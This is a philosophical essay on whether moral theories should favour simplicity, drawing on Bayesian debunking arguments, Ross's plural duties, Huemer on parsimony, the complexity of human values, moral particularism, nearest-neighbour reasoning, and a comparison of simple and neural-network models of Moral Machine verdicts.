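- Moral heuristics include rules of thumb such as "Don't lie", which misfires when a lie would save someone's life. A utilitarian may regard the ban on killing one patient to save five as a heuristic that misfires in the transplant case. An opponent can reply that adding up benefits is the heuristic, and that it is the one misfiring here.

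Psychologists who study factual mistakes can look up the correct answer, but there is no independent way to check a moral judgment. It would be circular to call people's answers about large rescues mistaken because candidate A is simpler, and then defend A on the grounds that those answers are unreliable.

### What a debunking argument can do

Another way to find shared error is to ask where a judgment came from. A debunking argument is that we hold a moral belief because of evolution, culture or some quirk of psychology, and should therefore trust it less. Yeo works out how much less in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*.

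Yeo treats an intuition like a medical test. Let h be a moral claim that starts with a credence of 0.5. Suppose that someone would have the intuition that h with probability 0.9 if h is true and 0.1 if it is false. Having the intuition then raises the credence in h to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

A debunking story changes the two probabilities. If it shows that people would have had the intuition with probability 0.9 whether or not h was true, the intuition is no longer evidence for h, and the credence falls back to 0.5.

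Confidence in h doesn't fall any further. Yeo argues that debunkers can conclude only that we should lower our confidence by some amount, not that it should end up below a fixed threshold. If our confidence in h had started at 0.8, the intuition would have raised it to 0.97, and debunking the intuition completely would return it to 0.8. Someone who had never counted the intuition as evidence would have no reason to change their confidence.

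How much a story should lower our confidence also depends on its details. Some stories imply that we would have had different intuitions if we had evolved or grown up differently, so we might easily have missed the truth. Others imply that we would have had the same intuitions even if the moral facts had been different. Yeo argues that the second kind should lower our confidence more. With the numbers above, we can represent the risk of missing the truth by reducing the 0.9 to 0.5, which leaves a credence of 0.83. Raising the 0.1 to 0.5 instead, so that the intuition often appears when h is false, leaves 0.64.

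This also applies to the case of the doctor and the healthy patient. If someone explains the usual verdict as a reflex against violence that people would have whatever morality required, utilitarianism regains only the credibility it lost to that counterexample. How credible it then is depends on its prior probability and on the other judgments. The same explanation may also apply to judgments that support utilitarianism, such as that it is better to save five people than one.

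The probabilities in a debunking argument are largely guesses. A doctor can measure a test's false positive rate by trying it on people known to be healthy. The equivalent for moral judgment would be to try it on claims known to be false, but the few moral claims that everyone agrees are false are unlikely to resemble the disputed cases.

### How noisy is the running example?

In the invented example, the answers to the two wordings differ by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, and the squares of these differences average 0.23. When two readings have independent errors of typical size s, their squared difference averages 2s², so

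s = √(0.23 / 2) ≈ 0.34.

That is far below 0.96, the value at which candidate A (y = x) would score better than candidate B (y = ax). It equals a factor of about 2.2 in ordinary multiples.

Even 0.34 is probably too high an estimate of the random error. Answers to the second wording average 0.45 higher. If we treat that difference as a fixed effect of the wording, the remaining scatter implies a random error of about 0.14.

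An error of 0.96 would also make people put very different outcomes in the wrong order surprisingly often. Suppose every life counts equally, and someone rates a rescue of 100 people and a rescue of 1,000 on separate occasions. They would rate the smaller rescue higher 23% of the time with an error of 0.96, compared with 2% of the time with an error of 0.34. None of the studies above ran this exact test, but people who are 99% stable on easy kidney pairs seem unlikely to have errors of 0.96.

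So random error of the observed size doesn't support A, and its defenders still need a shared error that gets worse as the number of lives grows. If A is true, the average answer at 1,000 lives should be 3, but it is 2.2, which is too low by a factor of about six. The answers to both wordings would have to be too low, the first by a factor of 13 and the second by a factor of three. The difference between the wordings shows that shared error of roughly this size can occur in these data, but it doesn't show that the error lowers the answers to both.

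Without evidence of such an error, a defender of A needs a strong prior. If s is 0.34 and the errors are independent, the judgments favor y = 0.74x over y = x by about 3,100 to 1. That figure is too high if the wording shifts four answers at once, because there are then fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, each wording counts as a single reading of a, and the two readings are 0.62 and 0.86. These are so far apart that the average over many wordings could still be close to 1.

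## Is there reason to expect values to be simple?

If there are moral truths, we have some reason to expect them to be simple, though less than scientists have to expect simple laws. A few conflicts with reliable judgments can cancel that reason. If values depend on human attitudes, evolution and culture have probably made them complicated, although some people may endorse simpler ones on reflection. Simple rules are easier to teach, follow and check, which can be a good reason to adopt them but isn't evidence that they are true.

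### One explanation or many

Most people agree that it is wrong to injure others, to break promises and to repay kindness with indifference. A utilitarian may explain all three by the suffering such acts cause. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), treated them as breaches of separate duties that don't derive from any deeper principle. He called these duties "prima facie", meaning that each one counts for or against an act but a weightier one can override it. He thought that no formula determines which duty is weightier in a given case, so people have to use their judgment.

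Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* adapts an argument for the single explanation from Elliott Sober's work on science. When two students hand in identical essays, a teacher suspects they worked together, because two people working separately would almost never produce the same text. In the moral version, if each of n kinds of act could be wrong or permissible independently of the rest, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of moral facts. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are m features it could be, there are only m combinations. With ten kinds of act and 20 features, one of which fits all the facts, the actual combination has a probability of 1 in 20 if a single feature explains everything and 1 in 1,024 if the moral facts are independent, so the facts favor the single explanation by 51 to 1.

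Some philosophers also distrust exceptions that nothing explains. Shelly Kagan calls a distinction "dangling" if a theory treats it as morally relevant but no broader distinction explains why. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin color matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped. The match does nothing to justify the principle. Kagan makes the same complaint about the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

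Zhao replies that most people still accept some dangling distinctions after thinking about them, such as the one between friends and strangers. Explanations also have to stop somewhere. Kagan himself assumes without explanation that failing to do the most good is wrong. To show that one unexplained distinction is better than five, he would probably have to appeal to simplicity, so a distrust of exceptions can't give simplicity much independent support. Apart from making an exception, the slaveholder's principle is also faulty because it serves his interests.

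### Trusting abstract intuitions

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, argues that realists should be ready to reject much of common-sense morality because so many of our intuitions are biased. Natural selection would favor people who believed they owed more to their own children, whether or not they actually did. Culture also shapes intuitions. Most Americans disapprove of polygamy, but an anthropological survey he cites counted 1,045 societies that practiced it at least occasionally and only 186 that were exclusively monogamous.

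In his view, these biases mostly affect intuitions about particular cases and familiar rules such as "Adultery is wrong". "Killing deformed human infants is acceptable" provokes much stronger feelings than "A being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing". But people test abstract principles only against the examples that come to mind, so they can miss counterexamples. The principle that if X caused Y, then Y wouldn't have happened without X seems obvious only until one thinks of a case where two assassins fire at the same man. The first bullet kills him, but the second would have killed him a moment later, so he would have died even without the shot that caused his death.

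Huemer therefore puts special trust in what he calls formal intuitions. These don't classify anything as good or bad, and only restrict how evaluations fit together. One is that "better than" works like "taller than": if one thing is better than a second, it is also better than anything the second is better than. Another is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. He uses the second to challenge the common view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they bring others a slightly greater benefit. Suppose two acts harm people in one of these ways:

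| | Effect on first person | Effect on second person |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Act 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

The common view forbids each act, yet doing both leaves everyone better off. Defenders of that view could give up the formal principle, insist that doing both is wrong, or argue that the second act is no longer the forbidden kind of harm when someone also performs the first. Huemer leaves these replies open. He offers the example to show how a formal intuition might overturn a popular moral conviction.

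None of this requires a preference for simplicity. Formal principles allow very complicated theories. Candidate C, which lists a separate value for each number of lives, satisfies the rule about "better than", as any list of numbers does. Huemer's method leads to a simple theory only if the intuitions that survive his screening support one.

Abstract intuitions may also be less reliable than he hopes. For example, he thinks biology is unlikely to have shaped the belief that value adds up, so that two lives are worth the sum of each. Williamson suspects that people add up reasons out of habit, even where adding gives the wrong answer. If Williamson is right, this intuition reflects an error that people share, which makes candidate A, on which every life counts equally, look better than it should.

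Huemer argues that even if most intuitions are false, as some skeptics think, we might still be able to pick out the true ones. Suppose a detective questions six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same license plate, and the other four report four different ones. The shared answer is probably right, since the chance that any two would hit on the same wrong plate by guessing is about one in 145 million. But the detective questions the witnesses separately, whereas people who grow up in one culture have influenced each other all their lives. A shared bias can also make their false intuitions fit together well, as common opinions about wives, servants and subjects did in Kant's day.

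### When a simple theory gets some cases wrong

Ross thought that loyalty to the facts was "worth more than a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity". He believed that the main moral convictions of ordinary people are knowledge, and that the principles of prima facie duty are as self-evident as mathematical axioms. Someone that confident in our judgments should give up a simple theory as soon as it clearly contradicts one of them.

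We can extend Zhao's calculation to show how much depends on this confidence. We keep the ten kinds of act and 20 features, but assume that we have only a fallible judgment about each kind of act and that errors are independent. We also assume that one feature fits so much better than the other 19 that we can ignore those. The table shows how strongly the judgments favor a single feature over unrelated duties.

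| Judgments the best feature contradicts | If judgments are 90% accurate | If judgments are 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 for a single feature | 46 to 1 for a single feature |
| 1 | 2 to 1 for a single feature | 2.1 to 1 against |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 against | 210 to 1 against |

So if our judgments are 90% accurate, the odds still favor a single-feature theory after one conflicting judgment, but not after two. If one bias affects both conflicting judgments, so that they are either both right or both wrong, the odds are again about 2 to 1 in the theory's favor. A utilitarian with evidence of such a bias is in a much better position than one who can only point out that people make mistakes.

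Zhao concludes that realists should let a simple theory overrule many of our judgments only if they expect moral truth to be simple or lack confidence in those judgments. Realists disagree about both. Naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simplicity because nature often has simple explanations. Non-naturalists think moral facts are entirely separate from nature, so they don't have this reason, and many reject general moral theories.

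### Do the reasons for simplicity in science carry over?

Parsimony is a preference for theories that posit fewer things or fewer kinds of things. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four explanations of its value in science and asks whether they also apply in philosophy. He tests them on the debates about whether the mind is physical and whether properties such as redness exist in addition to red things. None applies to either debate. He doesn't discuss ethics, where some of them apply slightly better.

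One argument for trusting simplicity is that scientists prefer simple theories and science has been very successful, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. Philosophy, including ethics, has no comparable record of successful predictions, technology or agreement. A method that works in science might also work in ethics, but the success of science alone doesn't show why simplicity works, so we can't tell whether the same reason applies to ethics.

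McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, thinks the record supports using parsimony only to avoid fitting random noise. He argues that philosophers' intuitions contain little such noise, and that their errors usually come from systematic bias, which preferring simpler theories doesn't reduce. The evidence on moral judgment mostly supports his view, since averaging over many people removes most of the noise without any preference for simplicity but leaves the shared effects of wording and order.

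Another explanation starts from the fact that there is a limit to how simple a theory can be, but not to how complicated. The probabilities of all the levels of complexity must add up to 1, so they must approach zero as complexity increases. Huemer thinks this is irrelevant to the debate about the mind, because "physical" and "not physical" aren't steps in an endless series. Moral theories with one basic duty, two, three and so on do form such a series, so the argument applies to them. But it restricts only the probabilities of very large numbers of duties. Someone could assign 9% probability to each number of duties from one to ten, and divide the remaining 10% among all the larger numbers. Seven basic duties, about as many as Ross listed, would then be as likely as one.

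A prior can also favor each simple theory over each complicated one without treating simplicity as likely, because there are more complicated theories. For example, 20 considerations that might be basic duties give us 20 theories with one duty and 77,520 theories with seven. Suppose we are 99% sure that there are seven duties, and give the other 1% to there being only one. If we divide each share equally, every one-duty theory gets 0.05% and every seven-duty theory gets about 0.0013%. A utilitarian could truthfully claim that utilitarianism is 39 times as probable as any particular list of seven duties, but it would almost certainly be false. (These counts also depend on how our language divides up moral considerations.)

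A more promising argument, according to Huemer, is that simple theories usually make more specific predictions, and so gain more support when those predictions come true. If a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment, a power cut is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, which could have happened hours apart. But suppose someone returns from six months away and finds both off. A power cut would have to be happening just as they return, so two separate faults are now more likely. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but its simplicity no longer counts in its favor.

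Zhao's argument for a single moral explanation is of this type, so it works only if the simple theory makes specific predictions. Utilitarianism can often be adjusted to fit people's judgments. If people think the doctor may not kill one patient to save five, a utilitarian can say that such killings would destroy trust in hospitals. If they had thought the opposite, the utilitarian could have pointed to the four extra lives saved. A theory that could fit either verdict gains no support from the one people give. A utilitarian who commits to a precise account of the consequences avoids this problem, but then has to accept the verdict that follows.

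Ross could also reply that his theory settles whether breaking promises is wrong. A theory that specifies all its duties in advance predicts the corresponding judgments perfectly, but it starts with a lower probability because it is only one of many possible lists. How much lower depends on how plausible its duties seemed to begin with, and Ross found his self-evident.

Huemer concludes that parsimony typically has no value as evidence in philosophy, though he allows that other explanations or other debates might be more favorable to it. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, is more hopeful but notes that Sober (2015) also reached a negative conclusion.

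### What evolution and culture produce

If values depend on human attitudes, we can ask what process shaped those attitudes. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this question because he wanted to know what goals people could safely give a very powerful AI. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he complains about people who believe they have found "the One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values follow. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the opposing thesis, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that states them is long.

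Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* argues from evolution that human values are complex. Natural selection gave people many separate desires, for such things as food, sex and friendship, which helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than a single desire to spread their genes. According to *complexity of value*, an index of posts on the subject, this origin gives us no reason to expect human values to be simple. Culture adds concerns that vary from one society to another.

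If our concerns accumulated through a series of accidents, it would be lucky if a short principle covered them all. As a rough comparison, in any given language, fewer than one in 500 long sequences of coin tosses has a description at least ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Expecting values to be complicated is compatible with preferring simple explanations in science, since natural selection is a fairly simple explanation of where our values came from and predicts that they will be complicated.

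But something can look complicated and still have a short description. The Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure, reveals new detail at every magnification, yet one line of mathematics defines it. Perhaps a short formula also generates our many moral reactions. Natural selection doesn't provide such a formula, because its products also depend on a long history of environments, which a short statement of the process leaves out.

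Arbital's *Complexity of value* holds that value has no simple core, whereas good reasoning about facts might have one, such as preferring simple hypotheses that match the evidence. A reasoner who has learned this core can apply it to quite new problems. If value has no such core, the success of simple methods in discovering facts is no evidence that there is a simple principle of value to discover.

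*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* supports the thesis with thought experiments and research on motivation, moral psychology and the brain. This is evidence about people's present motives, but people don't endorse all of them. Someone may be prone to gambling and wish they weren't. Someone else may get bored easily and, after thinking about it, see no reason to want future people to get bored too. A person who examined every inclination in this way might endorse only a few.

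Other concerns are likely to survive such an examination. Parents who ask whether they should keep caring more about their own children than about strangers will answer partly out of love for their children. People with a strong taste for simple principles will likewise rely on that taste when deciding what to keep. Reflection may therefore lead one person to a simple principle and another to a long list of concerns. The largest kidney study doesn't show which is more common, because its participants may have shifted toward fewer features out of tiredness. For now, a prior for the values someone would endorse should favor complexity, but less strongly if that person already cares a lot about having simple principles.

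### Revising judgments without moral truth

Huemer argues that anti-realists can't justify large revisions to common-sense morality, because a bias by definition leads us away from the truth and they recognize no moral truth independent of our attitudes. Zhao, by contrast, counts as a realist anyone who believes in moral truths in a demanding sense, even if human attitudes make them true. The difference matters for people who want to find out what they would endorse on reflection, because there is a fact about what they would endorse and their present judgments can be wrong about it. If the wording of a question changes their answer and they would disown that effect, it is a bias, since it leads them away from that truth. They can treat simplicity as evidence if they have psychological grounds for expecting their reflective values to be simple.

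Anti-realists in Zhao's sense can't do this. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and don't describe anything. Zhao doubts that quasi-realists, who accept this account but still want to speak of moral truth, can use the Bayesian argument. Disapproval varies in strength, but its strength seems to correspond to how wrong we think an act is, not how sure we are that it is wrong. The argument also needs the probability of one moral claim given another, and it is unclear what attitude could correspond to this.

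Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, compares ethics without moral truth to making a map with no territory. It is then unclear why an anti-realist shouldn't simply do whatever seems reasonable in each case. This policy fits the person's intuitions perfectly, which a statistician would call overfitting. But overfitting is a fault because it leads away from the truth, and if there are no moral truths, there is nothing for it to lead away from.

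Many people believe that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. A realist has to conclude that at least one of these beliefs is false. Some of Carlsmith's realist friends say that if they became anti-realists, they would stop caring about consistency and would no longer accept the conclusions they now find most unpleasant. These friends evidently value systematic principles only as a guide to the truth. The blogger Scott Alexander, an anti-realist, similarly says he would rather stop following an argument than agree that an enormous population of barely happy beings is better than five billion extremely happy people.

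Carlsmith thinks an anti-realist's freedom has limits. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, whatever they think about moral truth. But treating similar cases alike, or following a principle without exceptions, goes beyond this minimal consistency, and anti-realists need a reason to do it. Some say they just happen to like having systematic values. Carlsmith finds this preference too weak to outweigh things like suffering, death and joy.

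Others appeal to money pumps. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X may pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start. Carlsmith replies that people rarely meet such exact circles in real life, and that escaping one means giving up a preference they really have. The argument also supports consistency, not simplicity. Candidate C again ranks rescues consistently, so nobody could pump money out of a person who followed it, even though no principle connects its four values.

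In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith looks for a better answer in how reflection helps people understand what they are doing and take responsibility for it. Someone might reflect in this way and still decide that several unrelated things matter. Zhao also allows anti-realists to resolve contradictions that cause trouble and drop distinctions that they can't endorse once they notice them. But he denies that these reasons for revision justify discarding much of ordinary morality in favor of a simple theory.

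### Wanting simplicity for other reasons

Many countries let people vote from the age of 18. This rule is useful because officials can apply it easily and can't use it to exclude people they dislike, even though political judgment doesn't suddenly appear at that age. A simple value principle can have the same advantages, but they have no bearing on how likely it is to be correct.

Zhao considers whether such advantages could justify anti-realists in preferring simple moral theories, and raises several objections:

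- Convenience seems the wrong kind of reason. That a theory is easy to use doesn't even partly justify killing one person to save five.
- It is unclear how much fit we should sacrifice for convenience. Realists can compare fit and simplicity by how much each one raises the probability that a theory is true, but anti-realists have no common measure for the two.
- Simple theories often aren't convenient. People make most everyday moral judgments quickly and without effort, whereas a utilitarian may need to predict the effects of many possible acts. Since Mill, utilitarians have recommended easier rules for everyday use.

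Jonathan Bennett's reason for wanting general principles is more personal. He wishes to be "whole and interconnected", with his particular attitudes following from broader ones. That may be a good reason to run his own life this way, but moral principles also apply to other people. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, one member shouldn't insist on a film. Likewise, Zhao argues, a personal taste for simplicity doesn't entitle anyone to condemn others for refusing to kill one person to save five.

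These objections are weaker when people are choosing a rule for an institution. Suppose a hospital allocates kidneys by a published formula that counts only the years of life gained and the time spent waiting. An experienced doctor who considers everything about each patient might make better choices. But patients can check the formula, and a doctor can't quietly move a friend up the list. Fairness and transparency can therefore justify using the formula even if everyone agrees that it leaves out things that matter.

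The exchange rate that Zhao finds missing is also easier to estimate here. The hospital could compare the formula's choices with those of a panel of doctors and judge whether the protection against favoritism is worth the cases in which the formula does worse. That judgment might change if the hospital found another way to prevent favoritism, even though the value of the patients' lives would stay the same.

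A rescue service could likewise decide to count every life equally, as candidate A does, so that its staff never have to defend a discount for larger groups. Its managers could do this while believing that candidate B is probably the correct account of value. But if they gave A a higher prior because it is easy to administer, they would be treating its convenience as evidence that it is correct.

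## Can judgments be extended to new cases without a simple principle?

People can extend their judgments without a simple principle by treating a new case like the judged cases it most resembles. But this method assumes that similar cases deserve similar verdicts, and someone has to choose what counts as similar. In a test on 15 million verdicts about driverless cars, a flexible model with no moral principles built in predicted the verdicts slightly better than a simple model did, though the simple model predicted better on small samples of them.

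### Reasons that change sides

Moral philosophers usually assume that a morally relevant feature always counts in the same direction. The blog post *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* illustrates this with adultery, which may involve deceit and broken promises as well as love and happiness. We may not know what to think of an affair overall, but we think we know which of these features count for it and which count against it.

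The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this assumption. According to his holism about reasons, a feature that favors an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humor is normally a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, the humor may stop being a reason at all, rather than remain a reason that the offense outweighs. If everyone is too somber, the humor may count for more than usual.

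For a statistician, this is a claim about what kind of formula could fit our judgments. The simplest kind adds up the features:

rating = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Each f is 1 if the act has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a fixed weight. If holism is true, no formula of this kind can be right in general, because the weight of one feature depends on which others are present. One can allow for this by multiplying features together. In the made-up formula

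rating = 2·funny − offensive − 3·funny·offensive,

an inoffensive joke scores 2, a plain insult −1 and a funny insult −2. Humor improves an inoffensive remark and makes an offensive one worse.

Holism is the best-known argument for moral particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles. But the formula about remarks is a short principle without exceptions. Opponents of particularism point out that, as in this formula, a reason can count for an act in some cases and against it in others while still following a regular pattern. Kant, for example, arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favor of an act only if the happiness and the means of achieving it are consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that fitted the moral facts would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being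 good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are not good.

Others deny that the same reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. They include the context in the reason, so the reason for making the remark is that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome. One objection is that reasons described this fully would seldom recur. That would be a drawback in curve fitting too, since a term that applies to only one case can't help predict others.

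Both sides generally agree that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So a table could in theory give the right verdict for every possible situation. Neither side counts this table as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant details and wouldn't explain anything. It would be like a much larger version of candidate C, the list of separate values for saving different numbers of lives.

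### The argument from learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe someone who learns that an act involves breaking a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after hearing that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again after hearing that many more people died as a result.

Dancy could welcome these reversals, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern behind our use of moral words. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, no one could learn to do this from the examples.

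The argument is strong against a table of verdicts with no pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern is simple. Suppose ten yes-or-no features can matter morally, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of situation. The table needs a separate entry for each kind. A formula that adds up the features needs ten weights, or 55 if every pair of features also gets its own weight. Someone who has heard verdicts on 200 kinds of situation might estimate the 55 weights fairly well, but would know nothing about the other 824 entries in a table without a pattern. So a person can learn a formula that is far too long to state in a sentence.

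Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a related argument about moral skill. They argue that a wise person can judge a wide range of new situations correctly. They think this is possible only if a finite number of features can serve as reasons, and a finite number of circumstances can cancel or alter those reasons in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that we regularly gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles. They also say the argument exaggerates what wise people can do, since a moral skill might work in most situations and still fail in utterly new ones.

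Particularists have also defended shapelessness, the idea that right acts share no descriptive pattern. Tsu argues in *Shapelessness and predication* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling argument against it, and that there is some good reason to believe it. But if shapelessness is true, particularists need to explain how we get from old cases to new ones without such a pattern. Some compare moral judgment to perception and say that an experienced person just sees what to do. Their opponents reply that people also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules, so someone can follow a rule without being able to state it.

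### Classifying new cases by similarity

Harman (2005), in *Moral particularism and transduction*, argues that it can be reasonable to accept a particular moral judgment without first accepting, even tacitly, a general principle that has no exceptions. His reason is that statistical learning theory shows that inferring directly from known cases to new ones can work better than generalizing first. He adds that whether people actually reason this way is a difficult empirical question.

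The simplest way to classify cases by similarity is the nearest-neighbor method:

1. Describe every judged case by a set of features.
2. Choose a formula for the distance between two cases.
3. When a new case comes up, find the judged case closest to it.
4. Give the new case the same verdict.

A more cautious version finds the k closest cases and takes a majority vote, or an average if the verdicts are numbers. If k is 1, the method copies every random error in the judgments. If k equals the number of judgments, every new case gets the same verdict. Choosing k therefore means trading variance against bias, just like choosing how many adjustable numbers to put in a formula.

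People can use this method without stating a principle, but Harman and Kulkarni (2009) point out in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* that it still defines a rule. Once the judged cases and the distance measure are fixed, every possible new case has a definite answer. The rule may be very long, since it includes all the judged cases.

Harman and Kulkarni, following the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, use "transduction" more specifically for methods that also take into account which new cases have come up, before anyone knows the right verdicts on them. Suppose someone rates lies by harm, from 0 to 10, and has judged only two, a lie at 1 permissible and a lie at 9 wrong. A new lie at 5.5 is closer to 9, so the nearest-neighbor method classifies it as wrong. Now suppose the lies awaiting a verdict are at 2, 3, 4, 5, 5.5 and 8. A transductive method might draw the line in the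 widest gap, between 5.5 and 8, and classify the lie at 5.5 as permissible. If the other lies had been at 2, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5, the widest gap would have been between 2 and 5.5, and the method would have classified the same lie as wrong.

Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, offer transduction as a possible account of one kind of particularism. They also suggest that it could explain some experimental results that people have interpreted as signs of inconsistency or irrationality. It might explain the order effects in the previous sections, where people rated diverting the boxcar differently after reading about pushing someone. If they were reasoning transductively, they used the pushing case to help decide where to draw the line. That would make the change more reasonable, but the two ratings of the same act would still conflict.

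### What counts as similar

Nearest-neighbor methods work well when nearby cases have nearly the same right answer. We can state this exactly. Let f(x) be the right rating of case x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two cases. Suppose there is a number L such that, for every pair of cases,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Then copying an accurate rating from a case at distance d produces an error of at most L·d. If L is small, ratings change smoothly, and the error stays small even when the closest judged case is some way off. But if an option can go from best to forbidden as soon as it requires a killing, L may have to be so large that the bound is useless. Smoothness is one of the things people mean by simplicity, so this method still relies on a preference for simple patterns.

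This preference depends on how distance is measured, just as the length of a principle depends on the language it is written in. In the invented example about saving N lives, suppose we estimate the value of saving 50 lives by copying the average answer for the closest N. On an ordinary scale, 50 is closer to 10 than to 100, so saving 50 lives comes out about 6 times as good as saving one. On a logarithmic scale, 50 is closer to 100, so it comes out about 32 times as good. The judgments in the table give no reason to prefer either scale.

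With more than one feature, we also have to decide how much each one contributes to the distance. Suppose someone has judged two cases:

- It is permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- It is wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save two.

The new case is pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley. It matches the diverted trolley in the number of lives saved, and the transplant in using someone's body to save others. Suppose the distance between two cases is the difference in the number of lives saved, plus w if only one of them uses a person's body in this way. The footbridge is then at distance w from the diverted trolley and distance 3 from the transplant, so pushing the man is permissible if w is below 3 and wrong if w is above 3. A utilitarian would set w to zero, so choosing w means taking a side in the dispute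 that the method was supposed to avoid.

One could estimate w from the judgments by trying different values and seeing which best predicts held-out cases. That makes w an adjustable number like any other. Someone still has to choose the features, and Harman and Kulkarni describe choosing how to represent them as "much more an art than a science".

The method also needs many judgments if there are several features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and we divide that range into tenths and want at least one judged case for every combination. That takes 10 cases for one feature and 1,000 for three. The largest kidney study described each patient by eight features, which would take 100 million. A formula that adds up eight weighted features has only eight weights to estimate, so a few dozen good judgments may be enough if the formula is roughly right.

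This disadvantage disappears with unlimited judgments. Harman and Kulkarni note that the expected error of certain nearest-neighbor methods approaches that of the best possible rule, whatever the pattern, provided that old and new cases come from the same source. But they also hold that nobody can learn from data without some restriction on the rules, in line with the no-free-lunch result. Particularists can drop the preference for short principles only if they adopt some other preference.

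### A simple and a flexible model on 15 million verdicts

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared simple and flexible models on data from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contained up to 20 kinds of character, such as girls, old women, doctors, criminals and dogs, and in some dilemmas one group was crossing illegally.

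Their simple models gave each group a value v, and turned the two values into a probability:

P(save left group) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right)).

If the values are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the left group's value is higher by 1, it is 73%. Agrawal and colleagues' utilitarian model adds up a separate value for each character. Their deontological model (named after moral theories based on duties) leaves out the characters and applies two penalties, one if saving the group requires the car to swerve and one if the group is crossing illegally. A hybrid model with 22 adjustable numbers combines the two.

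The flexible model was a neural network, a formula with many layers of adjustable numbers. It had over 3,000 of them, which is very few by the standards of current AI, and it received the same information. It did not have to add up values, and it could even have given a girl on the left a different value from a girl on the right.

Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. They split the data by dilemma, so a model couldn't succeed by reproducing other people's answers to the same dilemma.

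| Model | What it uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | two penalties | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | a value for each of 20 kinds of character | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | both of the above | 75.6% |
| Revised hybrid | the hybrid plus further principles and combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 adjustable numbers | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | the answers people gave to each dilemma | 80.4% |

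Agrawal and colleagues tested the lookup table on the same answers it was built from, so it isn't a real competitor. Its score is roughly the best any model could achieve when people disagree about the same dilemma. If guessing scores 50%, the hybrid achieves 84% of the possible improvement over guessing and the neural network 88%.

On small samples, the simple models predicted very well and the neural network poorly. The simple models hardly improved with more data, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook them. Philosophers with a few dozen judgments have a small sample, for which 22 adjustable numbers may already be too many.

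The results also show why statistical penalties for complexity stop mattering in very large samples. AIC adds 2 points for each adjustable number, so it adds about 6,000 points for the network's 3,000. With millions of judgments, that is far less than a hundredth of a point per judgment. This penalty was too small to keep the network from having a lower, and therefore better, normalized AIC than the hybrid (0.999 versus 1.052).

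### What the simple model missed

Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to improve the hybrid. They looked for dilemmas where the hybrid's predictions differed most from the network's, and added principles to the hybrid to close the gap. They didn't compare the hybrid with people's answers directly because many of the largest gaps there come from random errors in the answers. Once the network's own errors are small enough, its predictions are a better guide to the real pattern than the answers are. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues assumed this was so when the network predicted better than the simple model.

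The dilemma where the hybrid's prediction was furthest from the data shows what this avoids. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and the alternative was to hit a dog and three cats. Of 649 participants, 99.4% supposedly chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11–26% did. The hybrid had predicted 12% for this dilemma, and the network had predicted 17%.

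Chance variation among 649 people can't plausibly produce the odd result, though Agrawal and colleagues call it noise. Something must have affected nearly all the answers to that dilemma. Collecting more answers in the same way might not have helped, but comparing the dilemma with similar ones exposed the problem at once. Such a comparison can reveal a shared error only if the error doesn't also affect the similar dilemmas.

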